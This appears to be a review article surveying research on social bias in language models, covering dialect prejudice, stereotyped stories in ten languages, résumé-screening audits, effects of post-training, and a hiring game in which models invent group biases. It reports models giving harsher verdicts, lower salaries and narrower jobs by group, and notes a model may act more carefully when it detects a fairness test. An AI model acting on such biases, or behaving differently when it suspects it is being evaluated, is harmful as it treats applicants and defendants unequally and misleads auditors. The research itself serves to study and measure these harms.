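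African American English has grammatical features that standard American English lacks, such as "be" for something habitual. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and their translations into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" was more probable after the dialect version, the model associated it with the dialect. People who write differently also tend to write about different things, so the researchers repeated the test on 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

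The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun at Princeton in 1933, in which Americans picked from a list the five traits that best described an ethnic group. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were all in the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The human lists from those years also had some favourable words, such as "musical" and "loyal", but the models' lists had none. On average, the models' adjectives were less favourable than those in any of the human studies.

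The same models gave much more positive answers when asked openly about African Americans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", although the adjectives they associated with the dialect were all negative. Four of the five models were more positive than any human sample when race was explicit, and more negative than any when it wasn't.

Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match the writers to occupations. The jobs most associated with standard English, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Those most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, as well as singer and comedian. The strength of a job's association with a dialect accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

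In another experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unnamed crime, with a single text by the defendant as the only evidence. They convicted in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with standard English. Spelling and grammar alone could therefore change the verdict, though the percentages don't predict anything about real trials, because no court decides like this.

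Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the results. They tested this with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with texts containing artificial errors. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future or a missing "is", each produced stereotyped associations, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

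In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study on three newer but fairly small models, using 15 pairs of sentences. For each sentence, the models picked three adjectives from a list of six to describe the writer. The table shows how often they picked each adjective, with standard English before the slash and African American English after it.

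| Model | Intelligent | Smart | Brilliant | Lazy | Dirty | Stupid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 / 7 | 14 / 9 | 12 / 5 | 3 / 10 | 1 / 8 | 1 / 6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 14 / 6 | 2 / 1 | 10 / 13 | 10 / 14 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 10 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 15 / 14 | 14 / 11 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |

When the only choices were software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku chose janitor as the writer's job for 14 of the 15 dialect sentences and 8 of the standard ones. The other two models showed little or no difference between dialect and standard sentences on that question.

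Ullasci and colleagues call their study exploratory, and its sentence pairs should be better matched. One pair changes "I am exhausted after working all day" to "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a swear word as well as changing the dialect. In another pair, both versions contain "ain't" and differ only in "doing" and "doin". The study shows that the problem did not end with GPT-4, but it is too small to show how common the problem is, and it doesn't cover the largest current models.

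### Stories in ten languages

People mostly use chatbots for writing, where a stereotype can be hard to spot. Lin and Li give the example of two reference letters for 22-year-old students. Kelly's praises her interpersonal skills and calls her a pleasure to work with, while Joseph's calls him a natural leader. Neither letter is offensive, and a single pair could differ by chance, so the pattern becomes visible only over many texts.

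Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 recent models. Each request specified one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The models made up everything else. Other language models then extracted details such as the character's age, gender and job from each story.

Le Jeune and colleagues looked for pairs of characteristics that occurred together unusually often. If 10 percent of all characters worked in finance but 25 percent of the Jewish characters did, the ratio, known as lift, would be 2.5. They kept the 1,580 pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a significance test. Many were harmless, such as the link between being old and being retired. To identify the harmful ones, they had 247 people in the UK rate the pairs, and counted a pair as harmful if the median rater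 agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype.

All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The strongest of these models score close to the maximum on BBQ, so their ability to recognise a loaded question was a poor guide to the characters they would invent.

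The stereotypes varied with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages spoken in developing countries, while a link between women and administrative support jobs appeared in all ten languages. A model that passes a test in English may therefore fail the same test in Hindi. All the raters lived in the UK, so the study may have missed associations that are hurtful mainly to people elsewhere.

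The models' ratings of harm broadly agreed with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.62. Compared with people, the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and overrated the harm of those about gender, which safety training has concentrated on.

Small changes to the instructions also affected what the models wrote. Forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) asked models for stories about two characters, and almost all the stories were about cooperation and mutual support. They had to add prompts that called for conflict and disappointment to see a wider range of associations. The number of stereotypes counted in stories therefore depends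 on both the model and the instructions.

### Which stage of training puts the associations there

If the associations come from web text, a model should have them before anyone trains it to be polite. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated the models' top adjectives from −2, very negative, to 2, very positive. For direct questions about African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. Feedback improved the stated view but barely changed the hidden association, so the gap between them widened.

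This comparison covers one pair of models, which may differ in other ways. But Hofmann and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. Developers know to look for open racism, so they filter openly racist text out of the training data and reward polite answers. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike.

The results from *StereoTales* support the same conclusion, though less clearly. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which came from ten companies. Le Jeune and colleagues think shared web data are a likely cause, but they note that the companies also use similar methods of further training. Bai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that feedback could even make some biases worse. Human raters usually compare two answers and choose the better one, which might strengthen the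 biases that appear when a model compares two people.

Web text can contain a stereotype without being hostile if it gives a distorted picture of the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines a case that is easy to check. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, and occupations with more women do not have younger workers. Yet in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were consistently younger than men.

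Some of these images are accurate individually, and the distortion comes from whose pictures get taken and published. On the film database IMDb, where the celebrities' real ages are known, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. For ordinary jobs, Guilbeault and colleagues compared Google Images with the census by industry, because the census figures for individual occupations don't give age and gender together. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's images the men were older.

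Internet text has the same slant. In GPT-2 Large, which was not trained on human feedback, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. This is firmer evidence of a stereotype than the occupation figures in the work on word embeddings, where stereotypes largely matched the facts and so were hard to separate from them. Here there is almost no real difference for the model to learn, so the association must come from how people write and what they choose to write about. The result also shows that a stereotype can appear without feedback training.

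Guilbeault and colleagues found the association again in ChatGPT, which does have that further training. According to a summary by Nature Asia, they had it write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When they asked it to evaluate the résumés, it rated older men as better applicants than women.

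## Controlled experiments on decisions

The most direct way to test whether a model's associations affect how it treats people is to change only an applicant's apparent group and see whether the decision changes. Economists call this a correspondence experiment, and they used it on employers long before anyone used it on software. In a well-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received more interview offers.

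### What the design can show

In ordinary hiring records, Black and white applicants may differ in schooling, experience and much else, and nobody can measure all of it. Assigning names to résumés at random breaks any link between the name and the rest of the résumé. If résumés with one set of names still get more interviews, the names must be the cause.

The design is easier to apply to a model than to an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under eight names would notice, so researchers have to compare averages across many employers. A model can judge the same résumé under every name in separate queries, and researchers can repeat each query to see how much the answers vary by chance.

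In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model played a hiring manager and read 120 real résumés under different names. Some names were typically male or female, and others were neutral but came with pronouns such as "she/her". In separate queries, the researchers asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. The models were about 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Most of them also offered women less money, though the gap across all industries was under three cents on the dollar. The same model can therefore favour different groups in different decisions.

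A correspondence experiment can't show how often such effects harm people, because that depends on which employers use a model, what they tell it to do, how close the competition is and whether a recruiter checks the result. Outsiders rarely have this information. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* points out that hiring systems are often proprietary, which keeps independent researchers from testing them. Most of the experiments therefore use general-purpose models with prompts that the researchers wrote.

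Tests that change only the name also miss discrimination based on the rest of the file. Amazon's models marked down résumés containing the phrase "women's chess club captain". Putting a man's name on such a résumé might have made no difference, because the phrase would still have been there.

### Résumés that models write and then judge

Job seekers use language models to write applications, and employers use them to sort the results. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan studied both steps together. Elass (2024) preregistered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. A model would write résumés for job seekers described as women, as men, or with no mention of gender, and models would then screen the résumés. The finished paper, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the journal PNAS on 16 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume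 Writing and Screening* (2026).

The researchers had six models (Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 for each model and occupation. Antipov (2026) describes the results in detail in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news report. In women's résumés, the models more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still identify from the wording whether a résumé was for a man or a woman 81 percent of the time.

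This is a clear example of proxies for gender remaining after names are removed, but a model wrote the text knowing the person's gender. Résumés that people write themselves may reveal less. ChatGPT showed a similar tendency in the work by Guilbeault and colleagues on age. It presented women as younger and less experienced than men (Stanford University, 2025).

When the models scored the résumés, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where they hold fewer than 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

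When an employer interviews only the highest scorers, even a 2.7 percent difference in scores can decide whether an applicant near the cutoff gets an interview. In a simulation of this screening step, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be selected.

The researchers also separated the effects of the wording and the gender label. Some models gave the same document a different score when the label changed from female to male. The models' choice of wording also affected the scores, so a woman could be disadvantaged both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model judged it.

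Giving the models details of a candidate's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped, but the bias in scoring persisted. The contrast between the experiments on Chilean surnames and those on Julia and Ben suggests that associations matter mainly when a model has little other information, but this seems to hold better for writing than for judging.

The models also recommended salaries, and when they were given the candidate's gender, they suggested 1.6 percent less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large gender pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. Both figures are far smaller than the actual pay gap. Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026) reports that a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses also found that salary advice for the same candidate differed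 by gender. Someone who asks a chatbot what salary to request is unlikely to ask again as the opposite sex, so they would have no way of noticing the difference.

### Ten models before and after post-training

The Bocconi models had all been through post-training, so their results can't show which stage of training the bias comes from. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten developers, each in its base and post-trained forms. It included only models that anyone can download and that fit on a single graphics processor. These have 14 to 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so they are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

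The researchers built job vacancies and worker profiles from the statistics of hundreds of millions of online job advertisements and nearly 100 million career profiles, mostly from LinkedIn. The vacancies covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree but nothing higher, such as accountant, civil engineer and graphic designer. In each test, the researchers gave a model one vacancy and two profiles and asked it to choose which applicant to interview. Each profile listed the applicant's name, current job title, degree, university, graduation year and skills.

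In each pair of profiles, one stayed the same and the other came in eight variants, one for each combination of Black or white, male or female, and younger or older. The name signalled race and gender, and the graduation year signalled an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The researchers made ten pairs for each of 76 occupations and ran every variant 20 times, with the altered profile first in half of the runs, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

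Post-training increased the influence of qualifications on the models' choices. The researchers measured how closely each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. These measures explained 9.3 percent of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5 percent in the post-trained models'. Race, gender and age explained only 1.5 percent in the base models and 1.6 percent in the post-trained models.

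But post-training also made the models less favourable to older applicants. To estimate the change, the researchers fitted an equation to the results of all the models together. Leaving out the terms for race, gender, qualifications, occupation and model family, it has this form:

callback rate = constant + a × older + b × post-trained + c × (older × post-trained)

The variables "older" and "post-trained" are each 1 or 0. The gap between older and younger applicants is a in a base model and a + c in a post-trained model. The estimate of c was −3.6. Bone and colleagues describe post-trained models as "3.6% less likely" to call back older applicants, but the equation predicts a rate, so the figure means percentage points. If a base model chose younger applicants 51 percent of the time and older ones 49 percent, the gap of 2 points would grow to 5.6 in a post-trained model.

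Post-training shifted eight of the ten models against older applicants. IBM's Granite 4 changed the most, from no age gap to a 10-point gap. Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 moved slightly the other way. After post-training, all ten models preferred younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 points.

For one model, Olmo 3, the developer had also published versions from intermediate stages of post-training. The age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. Olmo 3 also improved most at choosing based on qualifications during this stage. Bone and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning the most likely source of the age bias in general, but the detailed evidence comes from this one model.

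Part of the age effect may come from how the profiles are built. They contain no work history, and changing the graduation year doesn't change the job title, so a senior project engineer who graduated in 1992 has taken much longer to reach that position than one who graduated in 2018. A model that had become better at judging careers might count this against the older applicant. That would still disadvantage older people, but it isn't quite the same as a stereotype about age. Guilbeault and colleagues found a preference for older men when ChatGPT judged full résumés, so the direction of age bias may also depend on what the application contains.

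### The same person rejected everywhere

Systemic rejection means that every system or employer a person applies to turns them down. It matters because someone rejected by one prejudiced employer can usually apply to another. In a large correspondence experiment, which also supplied the names for the study by Bone and colleagues, Kline, Rose and Walters found that US employers called back Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than white ones on average. The gap varied greatly between employers, so an applicant might avoid the worst of it by applying widely. That would help much less if most employers used models that favored the same applicants. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields of identical crops that a single disease can destroy.

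Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as a case of "systemic exclusion" if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant in fewer than half of the runs. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6 percent with the base models to 17.3 percent with the post-trained ones.

If ten models decided by tossing coins, at least nine of them would reject a given applicant in 11 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or about 1 percent of the time. If all ten always agreed, the figure would be about 50 percent, because one of the two applicants in each pair has to lose. The base models were close to the coin-toss rate, and post-training moved them about a quarter of the way towards the rate for full agreement.

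Most of this increase was unrelated to stereotypes. The researchers measured how much the models agreed about the effect of race, gender and age, and separately how much they agreed about everything else. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the first rose by 0.09 on average and the second by 0.38. The models mainly converged on which applicant was better qualified, which is what an employer would want from each model. This agreement still disadvantages an applicant who is always slightly behind a rival.

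The exclusion rate was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. Across the eight demographic groups, the rates ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 percent with base models and from 12.2 to 21.7 percent with post-trained models. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made the inequality worse. The gap between the best-off and worst-off groups did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but it narrowed in relative terms. The worst-off group went from being nearly three times as likely to be excluded as the best-off to less than twice as likely.

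In the experiment, models from ten developers working separately made far more similar choices after post-training than before. The 17.3 percent is not a forecast for the labour market, because all ten models judged the applicant for the same vacancy and against the same rival. Real job seekers apply for various jobs and meet different competitors each time. Employers also write their own instructions, and many have people read the applications.

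### Systems that act on someone's behalf

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company database. A model that gives fair answers might still take biased actions over a series of steps. Two studies from 2026 set out to examine this, but no model in either study operated a tool.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether prompts that imitate an agent's work change models' decisions about hiring, loans and the urgency of medical cases. Each invented profile came in six versions, with names that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model decided directly, reasoned first, imagined a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or had the option of requesting more information. A control condition added instructions of similar length without asking for reasoning. Each decision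 was made in a single query, and a model that requested information never received any.

The researchers first had to correct an error in their own method that greatly exaggerated discrimination. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the six groups with the gap between two runs of an identical profile, and found that the first was about 2.4 times as large. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1, two of them will differ by 1.13 on average, and the extremes of six by 2.53. The ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect on the scores, so nearly all of the apparent discrimination was chance. Any audit that compares many groups against a two-run baseline will make the same mistake.

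With the correction, 7,909 decisions by four models showed little effect from the names. The names made a consistent difference in four combinations of model and condition, all in hiring, and white men scored lowest each time. The effect was 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between identical runs, so repeating the query would usually change a score more than changing the name would. The researchers had predicted that disparities would grow as the task became more like an agent's, but the results didn't support this. Three of the four models came from the same company, and the question will remain open until somebody runs a comparable test with working tools.

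Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked beyond high-stakes decisions to everyday ones. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn each into a choice between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then made the choice while playing characters who differed in race, gender identity or politics, with 20 characters per group.

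This shows how a model imagines people behave, rather than how it treats them. The first could affect the second in a personal assistant that uses its user's background to guess what they want. Very conservative characters tended to avoid digital options, for instance by completing the census offline. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option. In 20 scenarios about how to communicate, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for white, Black and Asian characters.

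The atlas contains 506 scenarios with a statistically significant difference between groups, from 804 pairings of an activity with race, gender identity or politics. The researchers were searching for bias, so this result does not show that the model is biased in most everyday choices. When a scenario showed no significant difference, they could have the model write a new one, up to three times. With a 5 percent chance of a false positive at each of four attempts, about 19 percent of the pairings, or roughly 150, could have produced a significant difference by chance, which is too few to explain all 506.

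Alexander and colleagues then showed 500 Americans pairs of these cases and asked which needed review more. Participants prioritized choices with high stakes or broad relevance, and cases where every character in a group acted the same way. They cared less about the size of the difference. Some also judged a case by whether the stereotype seemed true to them, which suggests that people who check models for stereotypes may overlook the ones they share. In one scenario, women were more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren on meeting a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic.

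### Why audits disagree about who benefits

Studies of hiring seem to contradict each other. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked several mid-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for 332,044 real job advertisements. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, tested models on applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district and found that they slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Rozado (2026) describes experiments in which models chose between equally qualified men and women across a range of professions, and more often chose the woman.

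| Audit | Task | Who did better on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose a man or a woman for each job advertisement | Men, in most models |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Judge one résumé at a time | Women in hiring, men in pay |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate applications for teaching jobs | Women and non-white candidates, slightly |
| Rozado | Choose between paired résumés | Women |
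| Bone and colleagues | Choose between two profiles in 76 occupations | Black, female and younger applicants, in most models |
| Bocconi study | Score résumés in 98 occupations | Neither men nor women |
| Morla and colleagues | Decide on invented profiles for a job | Everyone except white men, where names had an effect |

The choice of jobs explains some of this. If models favour whichever sex already dominates an occupation, as the Bocconi researchers found, an audit's average depends on the occupations it includes. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also found that men and women each did better in the fields where they are common. Most schoolteachers are women, so one would expect a preference for women in teaching. But the mix of jobs can't be the whole explanation, because most of the models in Bone and colleagues' study tended to favour women even though the occupations included many kinds of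 engineer.

The format of the task also affects how much bias appears. According to Rozado, the preference for women in paired choices largely disappeared when the models rated each résumé separately. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4's bias shrank when it considered one person at a time. A model that has to choose between two equally good candidates needs some basis for the choice, even if the difference in its ratings would be too small to notice.

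Often that basis is the order in which the candidates appear. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini selected women 54.8 percent of the time, but it selected the candidate in its favoured position 92.8 percent of the time. Researchers who don't swap the order may mistake this position bias for gender bias. Swapping it can result in each sex being chosen half the time, even though the model has hardly compared the candidates. In *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation*, three models always picked the nurse who came first for technical and educational tasks, so male and female nurses were chosen equally often. For intimate care, however, changing the patient's gender moved the choice from the female to the male nurse 57 times and never the other way.

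Models' responses also depend on how researchers signal group membership. When the Bocconi researchers replaced an explicit statement of gender with a first name, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 did the opposite. Gerszberg and colleagues found that the pay gap in two of their models was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. Names that suggest race usually suggest social class as well. When Morla and colleagues asked how the names in their test came across, perceived class closely tracked perceived race. Bone and colleagues used about 500 names for each combination of race and gender. Using many names helps average out the oddities of individual names, but it doesn't remove the effect of class if most names in a group suggest the same class.

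Post-training is the most common explanation for results that favour women and minorities. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias may have overshot, but they had no base models to compare. Bone and colleagues did have base models, and their data support the idea only weakly, since overcorrection seems to describe some models but not models in general. Post-training moved their ten models towards Black and female applicants by between 1.1 and 1.5 points on average. The shift on race came almost entirely from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had favoured white applicants by about 7 points. Post-training brought both close to neutral, correcting a bias rather than overshooting. The average shift on gender fell to half a point when Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 was excluded, because that model's preference for women had grown from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

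The type of model can also affect the result. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* cites an audit of embedding models, which match résumés to vacancies by comparing lists of numbers. The audit found a preference for white names and a disadvantage for Black men. Embedding models don't converse, so their developers have less reason to train them to answer politely about race. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), on a study of five leading language models, stresses the need to examine race and gender together. Otherwise, a gain for Black women and a loss for Black men could cancel out, as opposite gaps between occupations do.

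Most audits use much shorter prompts than a recruiter would. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which an instruction to avoid bias removed disparities in a bare test but stopped working once the prompt contained realistic detail. A model may detect that two near-identical résumés with contrasting names are a test of fairness, and respond more carefully than it would to a long job description and a stack of varied applications. The only way to find out how a model behaves with an employer's actual prompt is to test it with that prompt.

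## Experiments in which a system learns from its own decisions

In a correspondence experiment, the model gets no feedback on how the people it chose turned out. An employer does, though only about the people it hired, and this affects whom it hires next. A language model can learn in the same way if the prompt for each new decision includes its earlier decisions and their results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They invented four groups, so that no training data could contain stereotypes about them, and made the groups equally good at every job. The models still ended up giving them very different jobs.

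### The hiring game

The model plays a consultant who fills 40 positions in an imaginary town. Each position has four applicants, one from each of the villages Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model gets no information about the applicants except their village. It recommends one, immediately gets feedback on whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. It gets no feedback on how the other three would have done. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this, only that jobs may require different kinds of skills.

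The 20 occupations in the game fall into four classes by how competent and warm people expect the workers to be. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both. Lawyers rank high only on competence, and childcare aides only on warmth. The game comes from Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), who ran it with 1,310 online workers in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. Wu and colleagues used 200 of those participants as their human comparison group.

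The main measure, the stratification index, shows how far each group is confined to particular classes of job. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires in the four classes, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

H is 2 bits for a group spread evenly over the four classes and 0 for a group confined to one. The index is 2 − H, averaged over the groups and over repeated runs of the game, so it ranges from 0 for even spreading to 2 for complete confinement.

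Suppose ten Tufas get jobs, seven in the doctors' class, two in the lawyers' class and one in the childcare class. The three terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, which add up to an entropy of about 1.16, so the index for the Tufas is 0.84. The human participants' average index was also 0.84. The table gives an invented split for each main result.

| A split that gives this score (percent of a group's hires in each class) | Index | Who had this average |
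|---|---|---|
| 50 / 25 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 0.25 | Random assignment |
| 70 / 20 / 10 / 0 | 0.84 | People |
| 85 / 15 / 0 / 0 | 1.39 | Leading models |
| 97.5 / 2.5 / 0 / 0 | 1.83 | OpenAI's o3 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten random hires seldom divide evenly.

The leading models dated from 2024 and 2025, and each played the game 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4 had an index of 1.79 when it answered without reasoning first. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to people, with an index of 0.89 when it reasoned first, and its difference from them was small enough to be chance. In every model family, newer and larger models separated the groups more than older and smaller ones did. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which performed about the same as random assignment. Models with better scores on BBQ, the benchmark of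 loaded questions, tended to do worse in the game.

Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely more on past results, so after a Tufa doctor succeeds, they choose more Tufa doctors. A weak model that doesn't use the results will look fair, just as a weak model that sorts words at random appears to have no associations. Separating the groups also doesn't lower the stronger models' scores, because everyone succeeds 90 percent of the time and any way of choosing earns about 36 points out of 40. The models were doing what the instructions rewarded, and this harmed the groups they shut out of certain jobs.

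### Whether the names caused it

If the name "Weki" itself suggested menial work to a model, Wekis would end up as janitors in every run. To test this, Wu and colleagues measured how much a group's jobs differed between runs, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. The figure would be 0.75 if every run confined each group to a single class chosen at random, because two runs would then match a quarter of the time. So a group that did well in one run often did badly in the next, which suggests that the job assignments reflected something the model learned during the run.

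When the applicants came from real groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and the jobs were ones people stereotypically associate with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also separated the groups strongly. But the differences between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, which suggests that the models were mostly reproducing stereotypes they already had.

In another check, the models filled 400 single vacancies with no history to learn from. The index stayed below 0.25, the level expected from random assignment of 40 hires, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had no initial preferences. That conclusion is too strong, because with 400 hires chance would produce only about a tenth of that level. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered directly, and its job assignments also differed little between runs, at 0.30. Some of its extreme separation may therefore come from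 the names. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.04 on the check and 0.60 between runs, so the game itself must have produced nearly all of its pattern.

An association between Wekis and cleaning doesn't come from any human culture, so it falls outside Caliskan and colleagues' definition of a stereotyped bias. But a model that acts on it treats applicants the same way as one acting on an old stereotype.

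### Why early luck lasts

Anyone who chooses repeatedly among uncertain options faces a trade-off between exploring (trying options to learn about them) and exploiting (sticking with what has worked). *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) showed how this trade-off can create stereotypes without hostility, faulty memory or real differences between groups.

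The simulated learner uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems. It estimates a group's success rate as (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures), so the estimate starts at 1/2 for every group. If the learner tries a Tufa first and the Tufa succeeds, the estimate for Tufas rises to 2/3, and after a second success to 3/4. The estimates for the other groups stay at 1/2, though their true rate is 90 percent.

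At each step, the learner randomly draws a plausible success rate for each group, based on the results so far, and picks the group with the highest draw. That group is now usually the Tufas. The learner's estimate for them approaches their true success rate, but its estimates for the other groups stay too low because it seldom picks them and so collects little evidence that would correct the estimates.

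People behaved similarly in two experiments with 2,404 participants, who chose business partners from the four villages over 40 rounds. In the first experiment, those who made their own choices picked their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite 5 times. On average, they estimated that their highest-rated group would help them 86 times out of 100 and their lowest-rated group 42 times, although the true figure was 90 for all four. Participants whose partners were chosen at random gave average estimates of 93 and 76. Ranking each person's groups before averaging automatically produces some gap between highest and lowest, so the relevant comparison is between the two gaps, 44 points and 17. In the second experiment, which was five times as large, the gaps were closer in size, at 32 points and 22.

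The second experiment also included people who only watched another participant's choices and their results. These observers came to see at least as large a difference between the groups as the people who had made the choices. The stereotype therefore came from the one-sided sample, and other people could acquire it from the record. A program trained on the files of an employer who had hardly ever hired Wekis would have the same gap in its evidence.

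In the version with jobs, once people had found that Rekus made good custodians, they also tended to hire them as cashiers and dishwashers without having seen a Reku do either job. This generalising explains how a few lucky results can turn into a belief about what a group is suited to.

Wu and colleagues also tested groups that really differed. Each group succeeded 90 percent of the time in one class of job and 75 to 85 percent of the time in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, but even if the models had spread their hires evenly, 40 rounds would have given them only two or three hires for each pairing of group and job class, far too few to tell 90 percent from 85. They had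 little chance of identifying the best group, but still named one when asked.

### What reduced the separation

Letting the models reason before they answered usually lowered the index, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made no significant difference in three of the four models tested. It lowered the index in the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, but only to 0.91. Two models that used a tool to make the assignments, as an agent would, still scored 1.11 and 1.42.

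The pattern persisted in two other tasks, which offered no points for success. Models that placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities averaged 1.13, and models that assigned conscripts to military camps averaged 1.26.

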